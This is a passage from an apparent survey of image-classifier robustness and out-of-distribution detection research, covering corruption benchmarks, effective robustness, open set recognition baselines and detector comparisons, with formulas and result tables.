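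To test this, they added one wave at a time to small CIFAR-10 images, always at the same strength, and measured the error rate for each frequency. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The network trained on Gaussian noise was much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones, and adversarial training had a similar effect. When they added noise only in the narrowest low-frequency band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

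In another experiment, a filter in front of a network let only low frequencies through. Accuracy improved on noise and blur but fell on fog and contrast, the same trade-off that noise training produces. This supports the explanation that noise training causes the trade-off by biasing networks toward low frequencies, because the filter imposed that bias directly.

Training on low-frequency noise can reduce accuracy on fog, even when the noise matches fog's frequencies. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise with the same typical strength as the fog corruption at every frequency. Training on it improved robustness to low-frequency waves, as expected, but accuracy on fog itself fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. The fog noise matched the strength of the waves but not the way they combine into a hazy picture. Frequency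 can therefore explain why noise training hurts in fog, but it can't be used on its own to choose training images that will help.

### Resemblance between training and test images

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a better predictor, starting with a small experiment on motion blur. None of their training schemes included blur, but those that overlaid shifted or otherwise geometrically altered copies of an image made networks much more accurate on blurred images, while those that changed only colours did not. Averaging several slightly shifted copies of a photograph produces an image that looks blurred.

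AugMix does not apply blur to its training images, but it shifts and averages copies of each photograph, so the results may still resemble blurred images.

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues use a network that has had only standard training. Its last hidden layer turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\hat{f}(x)$. They describe any alteration $t$, whether it comes from training or from the test, by the average change it makes to these features:

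$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\bigr]$$

Each alteration thus becomes a point in the space of features. For a test corruption $c$, they take 100 random versions and average their points. They then draw a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ of 100,000 alterations from the training scheme and find the one that lies nearest to the corruption. The distance to it is the minimal sample distance, or MSD:

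$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A} \sim p_a} \bigl\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \bigr\|$$

Here the training alterations are drawn from $p_a$ and the test corruptions from $p_c$. If three sampled alterations lie at distances of 9, 7 and 1 from motion blur, the MSD is 1, because only the smallest distance counts.

Mintun and colleagues supported their use of the nearest point instead of the average with an experiment. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noisy images in training fell, the average moved steadily away from impulse noise, but the error stayed low until almost no noisy images remained. A few similar images seem to be enough to keep the error low, because networks can memorize rare training examples.

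They then trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, one for each subset of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer errors on a corruption when their augmentation scheme was closer to it. The networks shared an architecture and training settings, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation among published models. MSD worked poorly for brightness, possibly because brightness already varies so much between photographs.

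If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the image, and selected the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They set the severities so that the new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, would be about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with standard training. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results.

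The table below gives average error rates in percent, not mCE, for some of the ResNet-50s tested. AutoAugment applies a set of image operations chosen for accuracy on clean images, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. DeepAugment, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021), distorts training images by passing them through an image-to-image network with altered weights and activations.

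| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are almost tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Patch Gaussian also goes from 5.7 points ahead of AutoAugment on ImageNet-C to 0.9 points behind it on the new corruptions.

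The new corruptions are not harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation, and the models' errors changed by between a fall of 3.4 points and a rise of 1.1. But the size of the surviving gains depends on which corruptions were chosen for the final ten. Without two of them, a dark speckle and a checkerboard pattern, the error is 57.4% for standard training, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.3% for AutoAugment. Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would then keep almost none of their gains, while AugMix would still have an advantage of about three points. Mintun and colleagues admit that the dark speckle is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, which suggests that their distance measure misses some similarities.

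They propose developing a method on one set of corruptions and testing it on a dissimilar set, much as researchers keep development and test data separate. ImageNet-C's tuning corruptions resemble its 15 test corruptions too closely to show whether a method works on anything else.

### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

All of these tests alter clean photographs. To find out how models handle unaltered ones, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, covering artificial corruptions, adversarial attacks and several natural shifts. One natural test set, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs gathered by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's own test set. Another, ObjectNet, shows household objects in varied scenes and from unusual angles. Two more consist of single frames from videos.

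Among the 78 models with no special robustness training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Any technique that makes a model better in general will therefore also raise its accuracy on ImageNetV2, and a researcher could mistake this for robustness. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\bigr)$$

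Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are the accuracies of model $f$ on the standard and the shifted test set, and $\beta$ is the prediction from a line fitted through the 78 standard models after converting each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. On this scale, a step from 98% to 99% is larger than a step from 50% to 51%, because it halves the remaining errors.

The most accurate model in the study, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), is a large network trained with 300 million extra images. It scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts that a model with that accuracy will score 79.7% on ImageNetV2, but this one scored 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

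A technique can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers a model's ordinary accuracy by more than it helps under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of the model with the technique minus that of the same model without it:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful technique should have positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. On one test of whether models give steady answers across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points for effective robustness but −8.5 for relative robustness. They lost less accuracy than expected between easy and difficult frames, but an ordinary network was still more accurate on the difficult ones.

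Corruption training gave poor results on ImageNetV2. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 41.6% on the artificial corruptions and one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 58.3%, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose only from −0.8 to −0.1. Across all the models with a robustness technique or extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so differences in one account for roughly 6% of the variation in the other. For ObjectNet, the correlation was close to zero.

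The correlation with ImageNetV2 may be weak partly because effective robustness on it varies so little, from about −1.4 to 2.1 points across the whole study. Random error in such small differences lowers any correlation. The small range also means that no technique in the study improved robustness to this shift by much.

On video frames, by contrast, the correlations with corruption robustness were 0.61 and 0.52, and some of the ResNet-50s trained on a single corruption improved. On frames from YouTube videos, training on JPEG compression raised accuracy by 6.3 points over the ordinary network, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. Both networks also had positive effective robustness. This may be because video frames often contain compression artefacts and motion blur, but Taori and colleagues leave the cause open. The gains did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts.

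Taori and colleagues also checked whether any individual corruptions predict natural robustness better than the average over corruptions. Brightness was among the best predictors, with a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But when they trained a ResNet-50 on images of altered brightness, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.28, compared with −0.36 for the ordinary network. A corruption can therefore be a fairly good indicator of which models are robust even when training on it is of no use.

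Larger and more diverse training sets helped most. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes of ImageNet images instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5. However, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google dataset had −0.2. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of the standard training set, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change, so the number of images alone probably does not explain the benefit.

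### Paintings and sculptures

*The Many Faces of Robustness* reports the best result for corruption training on a natural shift. The paper introduced both DeepAugment and ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and found that DeepAugment improved accuracy on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues added the method and the test set to their study and confirmed the gain. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had 10.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, far more than they had seen on ImageNetV2. It also had some effective robustness on the video frames, about as much as networks trained directly on several corruptions.

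The method gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. No technique in the study helped on every natural shift. Extra training data came closest and helped on several, but some models trained with it gained nothing, including on ImageNet-R.

Taori and colleagues stress that robustness generally does not transfer, while *The Many Faces of Robustness* found that an augmentation method can help with a natural shift. Mintun and colleagues point out that the two groups used different artificial and natural images, and suggest that the findings might conflict because robustness carries over when the natural images resemble the artificial ones. This seems plausible for ImageNet-R, because a painting changes colours and textures while keeping shapes, and many of DeepAugment's distortions do something similar. The photographs in ImageNetV2 differ from the originals in ways that are hard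 to see or describe, so it is unclear what distortion would imitate them. Mintun and colleagues did not test their explanation on natural images.

### Choosing better corruptions

Taori and colleagues averaged over a large set of corruptions that earlier researchers had chosen for other reasons. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) argue in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that the choice of corruptions matters, and that researchers can make a benchmark more informative without collecting new photographs.

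They start by measuring how far training on one corruption helps with another. For corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train a network $m_1$ on the first, a network $m_2$ on the second, and a standard network on clean images only. $R_c^m$ is the accuracy of network $m$ on images with corruption $c$, divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlapping score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{standard}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{standard}}}\right)\right\}$$

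Suppose training on blur raises $R$ for blurred images by 0.4, while training on noise raises it by 0.1. The first fraction is then 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If training on noise raises $R$ for noisy images by 0.3 and training on blur raises it by 0.15, the second fraction is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. The score is their average, 0.375. A score near one means training on either corruption is almost as good as training on the other, and a score of zero means training on one corruption gives no benefit on the other, on average.

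Laugros and colleagues computed this score for every pair among 40 corruptions and grouped those with similar patterns of scores into six categories. Five have an obvious meaning: blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts, colour distortions, and spatial changes such as rotation. The sixth is a mixture. To check the categories, they measured how much accuracy 21 published models lost under each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for corruptions in different categories. This fits the earlier experiments, in which robustness spread to similar corruptions but seldom to others.

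They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks from the 40 corruptions and tested how well each one predicted the models' losses on five natural test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, a set of sketches, and ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Three properties of a benchmark made a difference:

- **The number of categories it covers.** With six corruptions in total, the average correlation with the natural losses was 0.668 when they came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six.
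- **The balance between categories.** Benchmarks with twelve corruptions had an average correlation of 0.740 when every category supplied two. In the most unbalanced ones, where a few categories supplied most of the corruptions, it was 0.680.
- **The number of corruptions.** With all six categories equally represented, going from 6 corruptions to 18 raised the average from 0.716 to 0.748.

For comparison, Laugros and colleagues tested ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model changes its answer as an image gradually changes. The better of the two averaged 0.702. The new benchmarks were clearly better at predicting losses on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the sketches. But both older benchmarks did better than the new ones on ImageNetV2, and the researchers could not explain why.

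These correlations look much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the drop in accuracy from clean to shifted images, without correcting for each model's accuracy on clean images. They say that such comparisons need models with similar clean accuracy and that theirs met this condition. But their models include a small ResNet-18, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a large network trained on Instagram pictures, and in Taori and colleagues' study such models range from 62% to 84% on ImageNet. In that study, the ResNet-18 loses 35 points under corruption and the Instagram model loses 21. If more accurate models lose less on every kind of test, their losses will be correlated across tests even when no robustness technique has transferred.

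This objection affects the size of the correlations more than the comparison between benchmarks, since Laugros and colleagues used the same models for all of them. Their advice to cover many categories evenly is sensible for building a test. It also fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that methods with a broad range of distortions, such as AugMix, kept more of their gains than a narrow one such as Patch Gaussian. But the brightness experiment showed that a selection of corruptions can predict which models will do well on sketches without being good to train on.

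### Models trained on web images

ImageNet-C was designed for networks trained on ImageNet, where researchers could keep the test corruptions out of the training images. They can't easily do this for a model trained on a billion pictures from the web. Such a collection will contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs, so a good score on ImageNet-C may only mean that the model has seen similar images before.

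Taori and colleagues had the same difficulty with ImageNet-R. The models trained on Instagram pictures did better on it than almost all other models, but nobody outside the company knew how many of those pictures were paintings and sketches. Taori and colleagues wrote to the people who had trained the models to ask, and in the meantime could say only that the models had gained from a large, uncurated collection with an unknown share of paintings and sketches.

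One result suggests that exposure to the same corruptions is not the whole explanation. Mintun and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures and found an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on their new corruptions. Its advantage over a ResNet-50 shrank only from 20 points to 18.5, even though the new corruptions include checkerboards and artificial sparkles, which are presumably much rarer on Instagram than blur. The model is also a larger network, so the extra pictures may not account for all of its advantage. Mintun and colleagues also chose their corruptions to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, not unlike the Instagram pictures. Testing such a model on unseen conditions would require images unlike its own training data, which few outside researchers can inspect.

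## Does progress in recognising unknown classes carry over to other tasks?

Open set methods such as OpenMax deal with unknown classes, not corruptions or natural shifts. Whether their gains carry over to other tasks depends partly on what caused them. A method may be better at noticing unfamiliar objects, or its network may just be a better classifier, which anyone could have trained without the method.

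### Accuracy on known classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that a very accurate classifier does well on new classes, even though it has fitted itself closely to the old ones. They trained a small network on the standard benchmarks. CIFAR-10 uses six classes for training and four as unknowns, while the hardest benchmark, TinyImageNet, uses 20 and 180. They compared ordinary training, with the maximum softmax probability as the score, against two versions of ARPL, a leading specialised method. ARPL learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything the class is not, and treats an image as known if its features lie far from one of these points. The second version, ARPL+CS, also trains on artificial samples that stand in for unknown classes.

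Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting unknown classes. This figure may overstate the link, because the comparison mixes datasets as well as methods. Both tasks are easy on handwritten digits and hard on TinyImageNet, which would produce a correlation even if all the methods were equally good.

A test on ImageNet avoids this problem. Vaze and colleagues took published models from several families, all trained to classify the same 1,000 classes, and showed them images from other classes in the larger collection. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and detection of unknown ones was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99.

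They also trained a single network in different ways on TinyImageNet, which is better evidence of a technique's effect. The table gives accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones, both in percent.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, simple cropping | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, better learning rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| The same with stronger augmentation | 79.8 | 76.6 |
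| 600 epochs | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| The same with learning rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |

Vaze and colleagues chose the settings for augmentation and label smoothing by accuracy on known classes, so the rise in AUROC shows that a gain in ordinary classification carried over to open set recognition. The two measures don't rise at the same rate, though. The last step added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.8 points of AUROC.

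Their explanation concerns the length of the feature vector $\Phi(x)$ that the network computes for an image $x$. The logit for class $j$ is $w_j\cdot\Phi(x)$, where $w_j$ is a list of learned weights, and the usual training loss for an image of class $c$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -w_c\cdot\Phi(x) + \log\sum_{j}\exp\bigl(w_j\cdot\Phi(x)\bigr)$$

When the network classifies an image correctly, a longer feature vector lowers the loss, so training lengthens it. But when the network is likely to be wrong, a long vector makes the second term large, so the vector stays short. Images from unknown classes tend to get short vectors too. Softmax discards much of this information, because logits of 12 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 0. Vaze and colleagues therefore use the largest logit as the score, which they call the maximum logit score.

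### The earlier gains against a better baseline

Most open set papers had compared their methods with a softmax baseline that scored 57.7% on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues traced this figure to code that trained every model for only 30 epochs. Their simplest network, trained for 100 epochs, reached 68.9% with the same softmax scoring method. The next table shows how the specialised methods' lead changed when the baseline used the full improved training and the maximum logit score.

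| Method | AUROC on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, as usually reported | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| OpenMax | 69.5 | 57.6 |
| C2AE | 89.5 | 74.8 |
| ARPL+CS, as published | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| ARPL+CS with improved training | 93.9 | 82.5 |
| Baseline with improved training and maximum logit | 93.6 | 83.0 |

C2AE, the method with a separately trained decoder, was 17 points ahead of the old baseline on TinyImageNet and is 8 points behind the new one. Better training might improve it too, but Vaze and colleagues didn't retrain it. They did retrain ARPL+CS, and its average over six benchmarks differed from the baseline's by only 0.03 points. They also used the improved training on OSRCI, which generates fake images of unknown classes, and it reached only 62.6% on TinyImageNet.

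One specialised method, OpenHybrid, has a published score of 95.0% on CIFAR-10, which is still higher than the baseline's, but Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its results with a tenth of the original epochs and batch size. Specialised methods may therefore still bring gains, but the study shows that much of the reported progress could have come from training the networks for longer. This was harder for readers to notice because papers often left out accuracy on the known classes.

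### What makes a class new

Vaze and colleagues also criticised the benchmarks. In one, a model may learn aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks and then have to reject bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. It could succeed by detecting different textures or backgrounds, without recognising anything about classes. They also describe a model that has learned two categories from pictures of Labradors and British Shorthairs. A poodle is new if the categories are breeds but not if they are dogs and cats, and two training classes are too few to settle which is meant.

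The Semantic Shift Benchmark mostly uses datasets whose classes differ in one clear respect, such as species of bird or variant of aircraft. It describes each bird species by a list of how often each of 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, appears in its photographs. The similarity of two species is the dot product of their lists, after each is scaled to unit length. An unknown species counts as hard if it closely resembles at least one known species. For ImageNet, the benchmark measures how far apart two classes are in the dataset's tree of categories.

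On ImageNet, AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on the hard unknown classes than on the easy ones. Going from 1,000 random unknown classes to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. "Openness", the older measure of difficulty, depends only on the number of classes, so it leaves out the larger effect of which classes are unknown. Specialised training had no consistent advantage either. On birds, the maximum logit baseline scored 88.3% on the easy classes and 79.3% on the hard ones, against 83.5% and 75.5% for ARPL, a specialised method. On ImageNet, ARPL was ahead by about a point.

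### Open set and OOD methods on each other's benchmarks

Researchers in OOD detection usually take their unfamiliar images from a different dataset, so these images differ from the training data in style as well as in class. A popular technique in that field is Outlier Exposure, which also trains the network on a collection of outlier images $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{out}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{in}}}\,\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{out}}}\,\ell\bigl(f(x'),y_u\bigr)$$

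The first term is the ordinary loss on the training data. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, pushes the predictions for outliers towards $y_u$, which gives every known class the same probability.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested methods from both fields on both sets of benchmarks. The table gives the results for three ways of training a ResNet-18, all with the maximum logit score.

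| Training | AUROC, six OOD datasets | AUROC, four open set benchmarks | Accuracy on all of CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 90.32 | 95.45 |
| ARPL+CS | 95.05 | 92.30 | 91.02 |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.58 | 93.63 | 94.16 |

ARPL+CS, an open set method, also helped slightly with out-of-distribution detection, and Outlier Exposure helped on the open set benchmarks. But Outlier Exposure's open set gain came entirely from the CIFAR benchmarks. On TinyImageNet it scored 80.2%, below ordinary training at 81.3% and ARPL+CS at 84.8%.

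The maximum logit score, from open set research, worked well on both kinds of benchmark. So did the energy score, from OOD detection, which also uses the raw logits. ODIN, an OOD method that applies a temperature and slightly alters each input before scoring it, was much less dependable. On networks trained with ARPL+CS, it averaged 66.9% on the open set benchmarks, compared with 92.3% for the maximum logit score.

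Better classification does not always bring better detection. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mixup, which trains on blends of two images, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy slightly, to 95.81%, and left the average open set AUROC almost unchanged, but lowered AUROC on the OOD datasets from 94.4% to 86.6%. They suggest that mixup divides the network's confidence between two classes, which reduces the largest logit, and that the detection score depends on this logit.

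Outlier Exposure did not keep its advantage on larger images and more classes. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 scored 80.3% on the easy unknown classes of ImageNet and 88.3% on those of the bird dataset. With photographs of places as the outliers, Outlier Exposure scored 82.4% on ImageNet but 79.2% on birds. With 15 million general images as the outliers, it scored lower than ordinary training on both. Wang and colleagues found that detection got worse as the distance in feature space between the training and test outliers grew. The 300,000 random images used for CIFAR happened to resemble the test outliers, and replacing them with the larger collection made the CIFAR results worse too. Much of the technique's success on small benchmarks therefore depended on training outliers that resembled the test outliers.

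A method that scores well on open set recognition can also miss outliers that look obvious to a person. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used the maximum logit to flag two kinds of unfamiliar image. Its AUROC was 77.7% for photographs from CIFAR-10 and only 73.5% for random noise. The published figures for Outlier Exposure were 75.7% for CIFAR-10 and 95.7% for noise, so the better method depends on what one wants to detect.

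### Whether one detector leads across datasets

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared detectors on 16 pairs of training and OOD datasets whose classes do not overlap. Besides maximum softmax and ODIN, they tested the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features $e(x)$ lie from the average $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

$$s(x) = -\min_{c}\,\bigl(e(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(e(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

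The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary, so a deviation in an unusual direction counts for more. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only 3 when the networks had a tenth of the training data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of estimating $\Sigma$ from few examples.

Two small artificial datasets show that neither kind of score is best in general. In one, the outliers lie far from all the training points and from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is therefore very confident about them, and maximum softmax ranks every outlier as more familiar than every normal point, for an AUROC of 0%. A distance score gets 100%. In the other, the outliers lie close to the boundary and near a few stray training points, and maximum softmax gets 100% while the distance score gets 32.5%.

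Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, repeated the comparison with about 40 methods. They tuned the methods on separate validation images, whose classes did not overlap with the test classes. They also found no single best method. Their results for four detectors on ordinary networks show how much the detectors' ranking changes. Both the near-OOD and the far-OOD images show new classes.

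| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| OpenMax | 87.6 | 89.6 | 74.8 | 89.3 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

KNN measures the distance to nearby training examples, while ASH removes a large share of a late layer's activations and computes a score from the rest. ASH is the best of the four detectors on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10, so anyone who chose a detector by its results on the smaller dataset would have rejected it.

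Zhang and colleagues also tested augmentation methods not designed for detecting new classes. AugMix, made for robustness to corrupted images, also improved detection of unknown classes on ImageNet, raising near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 77.5% with maximum softmax and from 78.2% to 82.2% with ASH. It also raised ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points, which may explain part of the gain. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, DeepAugment lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and near-OOD AUROC with maximum softmax by about two points.

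Ranking the seven training schemes on that 200-class dataset by accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by maximum softmax AUROC, as Vaze and colleagues' account would predict. The two rankings don't match this closely when ASH is used instead of maximum softmax, and the most accurate network, trained with a variant of mixup, had the lowest near-OOD score of the seven. Better classification seems to improve some detection scores much more reliably than others.

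### Detectors that answer a different question

These changes in ranking may have a common cause. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a label is not evidence of a new distribution, and they make a related objection to scores based on features. A classifier learns the features that separate its training classes, but an unknown class may differ from those classes only in features the classifier hasn't learned. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs.

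To find out how much of the problem better scoring could fix, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and OOD images. A real detector can't be trained this way because it would need examples of the outliers in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from a difficult set of new classes. When it used the features of a very large model trained on internet images, its AUROC was still more than five points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, but they tested only linear separation of the network's final features, and a detector that used earlier layers might do better.

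When Li and colleagues selected the feature directions that worked best for detecting one out-of-distribution dataset, the Mahalanobis score improved on that dataset but got worse on others. If each kind of outlier differs from the training data in its own way, a score tuned to one kind will often work poorly on another.

Giving the network an extra class for "anything else" leads to the same difficulty. One classifier was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

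Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers in this way is "fundamentally flawed". Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that such detectors have blind spots that nobody can locate without knowing the outliers. Such a detector can still be useful, and ASH's 95.7% on far-OOD images is well above chance. Li and colleagues themselves say that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

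### A known dog in fog

If a classifier trained to recognise Labradors is shown a photograph of one in thick fog, the correct answer on ImageNet-C would be "Labrador". Wang and colleagues instead use ImageNet-C to test whether a detector can tell corrupted images from clean ones, so the detector should flag the photograph even if the classifier has named the breed correctly.

There are reasons both for and against flagging familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car whose vision system was trained only on daytime images. The system is likely to make more mistakes at night, even with familiar objects, so a warning would be useful. Li and colleagues reply that engineers design networks and augmentations to keep predictions the same when only the conditions change. If a network did this perfectly, it would give the same output for a photo of a dog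 in fog as for a clear one, and no score based on that output could detect the fog. Progress on the robustness benchmark would then lower the score on the detection benchmark.

"Full-spectrum" OOD detection gives classification priority. It counts the foggy Labrador as in-distribution and requires the detector to reject only new classes. Zhang and colleagues credit this setting to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). To test it, they add images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 to the known images and leave the unknown images unchanged.

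This makes the task harder for any detector that reacts to image quality. Suppose a detector ranks an unknown animal as stranger than a known dog 90% of the time when the dog's picture is clear, but only 60% of the time when it is foggy. Its AUROC is 90% on the usual test of clear images. If half of the known images are foggy, its AUROC drops to the average, 75%, although the detector and the unknown animals are the same.

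Zhang and colleagues found that the full-spectrum setting was a significant challenge for every current approach, and that data augmentation helps both there and in the standard setting. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say that existing detectors tend to overfit to differences in image conditions and ignore meaning. Their method, which models the features of each known class, beat earlier ones by 15 and 19 percent on two full-spectrum benchmarks.

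But methods built for this setting may not transfer back. Wang and colleagues tested SEM, a score from the 2022 full-spectrum paper, on ordinary open set benchmarks and got an average AUROC of 42.3%, worse than chance. A result that low could also mean the score needed adjusting for these datasets.

Wang and colleagues propose another way to judge the foggy photograph. Their "outlier-aware accuracy" counts a decision as correct if the system accepts an image and classifies it correctly, or if it flags a shifted image that it would have misclassified. If the classifier can name 60 of 100 foggy dogs, a detector that flags all 100 detects fog perfectly, but its outlier-aware accuracy is only 40%. One that accepts 55 of those 60 and flags 25 of the other 40 scores 80%. For a clinic with a new camera, this measure is probably closer to what matters than either benchmark alone. When Wang and colleagues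 averaged it over all thresholds, using maximum softmax, ordinary training scored 0.661, ARPL 0.664 and Outlier Exposure 0.623.

### What the specialised methods cost

Tran and colleagues claim that open set methods often harm other tasks. This applies more to methods that change how a network is trained than to methods that only compute a score, such as the maximum logit, from a trained network. Such a score can do harm only when a system acts on it, for example by rejecting foggy photographs that the network could have classified correctly.

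Special training can do more damage, including to accuracy on known classes. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on the 200-class ImageNet dataset for eleven methods that alter training to improve detection. Ten scored below the 86.4% achieved by ordinary training. Seven of the ten lost less than one point, ARPL lost 2.4 and UDG lost 18. ARPL was also worse at near-OOD detection, with a lower AUROC than an ordinary network using maximum softmax.

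The effect on accuracy varies with the dataset. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ARPL+CS was 4.4 points less accurate than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, but 3.5 points more accurate on the 20 known classes of TinyImageNet.

Accuracy under distribution shift has had much less attention. Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, one with Outlier Exposure and one without. Outlier Exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10%. They explain that training makes the network uncertain about a large and varied set of images, and that this uncertainty extends to unusual images of known classes. This is the clearest support for Tran and colleagues' claim, because Li and colleagues compared the same network with and without the technique.

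This result also comes from a single experiment on small images, and the amount of harm may depend on the training method. Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of ordinary accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues found a loss of only 0.4 points with the same type of network and outlier collection. None of these groups included calibration or learning from few examples in their main comparisons, so those comparisons can't show whether open set training harms those tasks.

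## Can one confidence score serve calibration, error detection and abstention?

A clinic may want to use a classifier's confidence score as a probability (calibration), to find mistakes (error detection) and to choose which photographs to send to an ophthalmologist (abstention). A technique that improves the score for one use may not improve it for the others.

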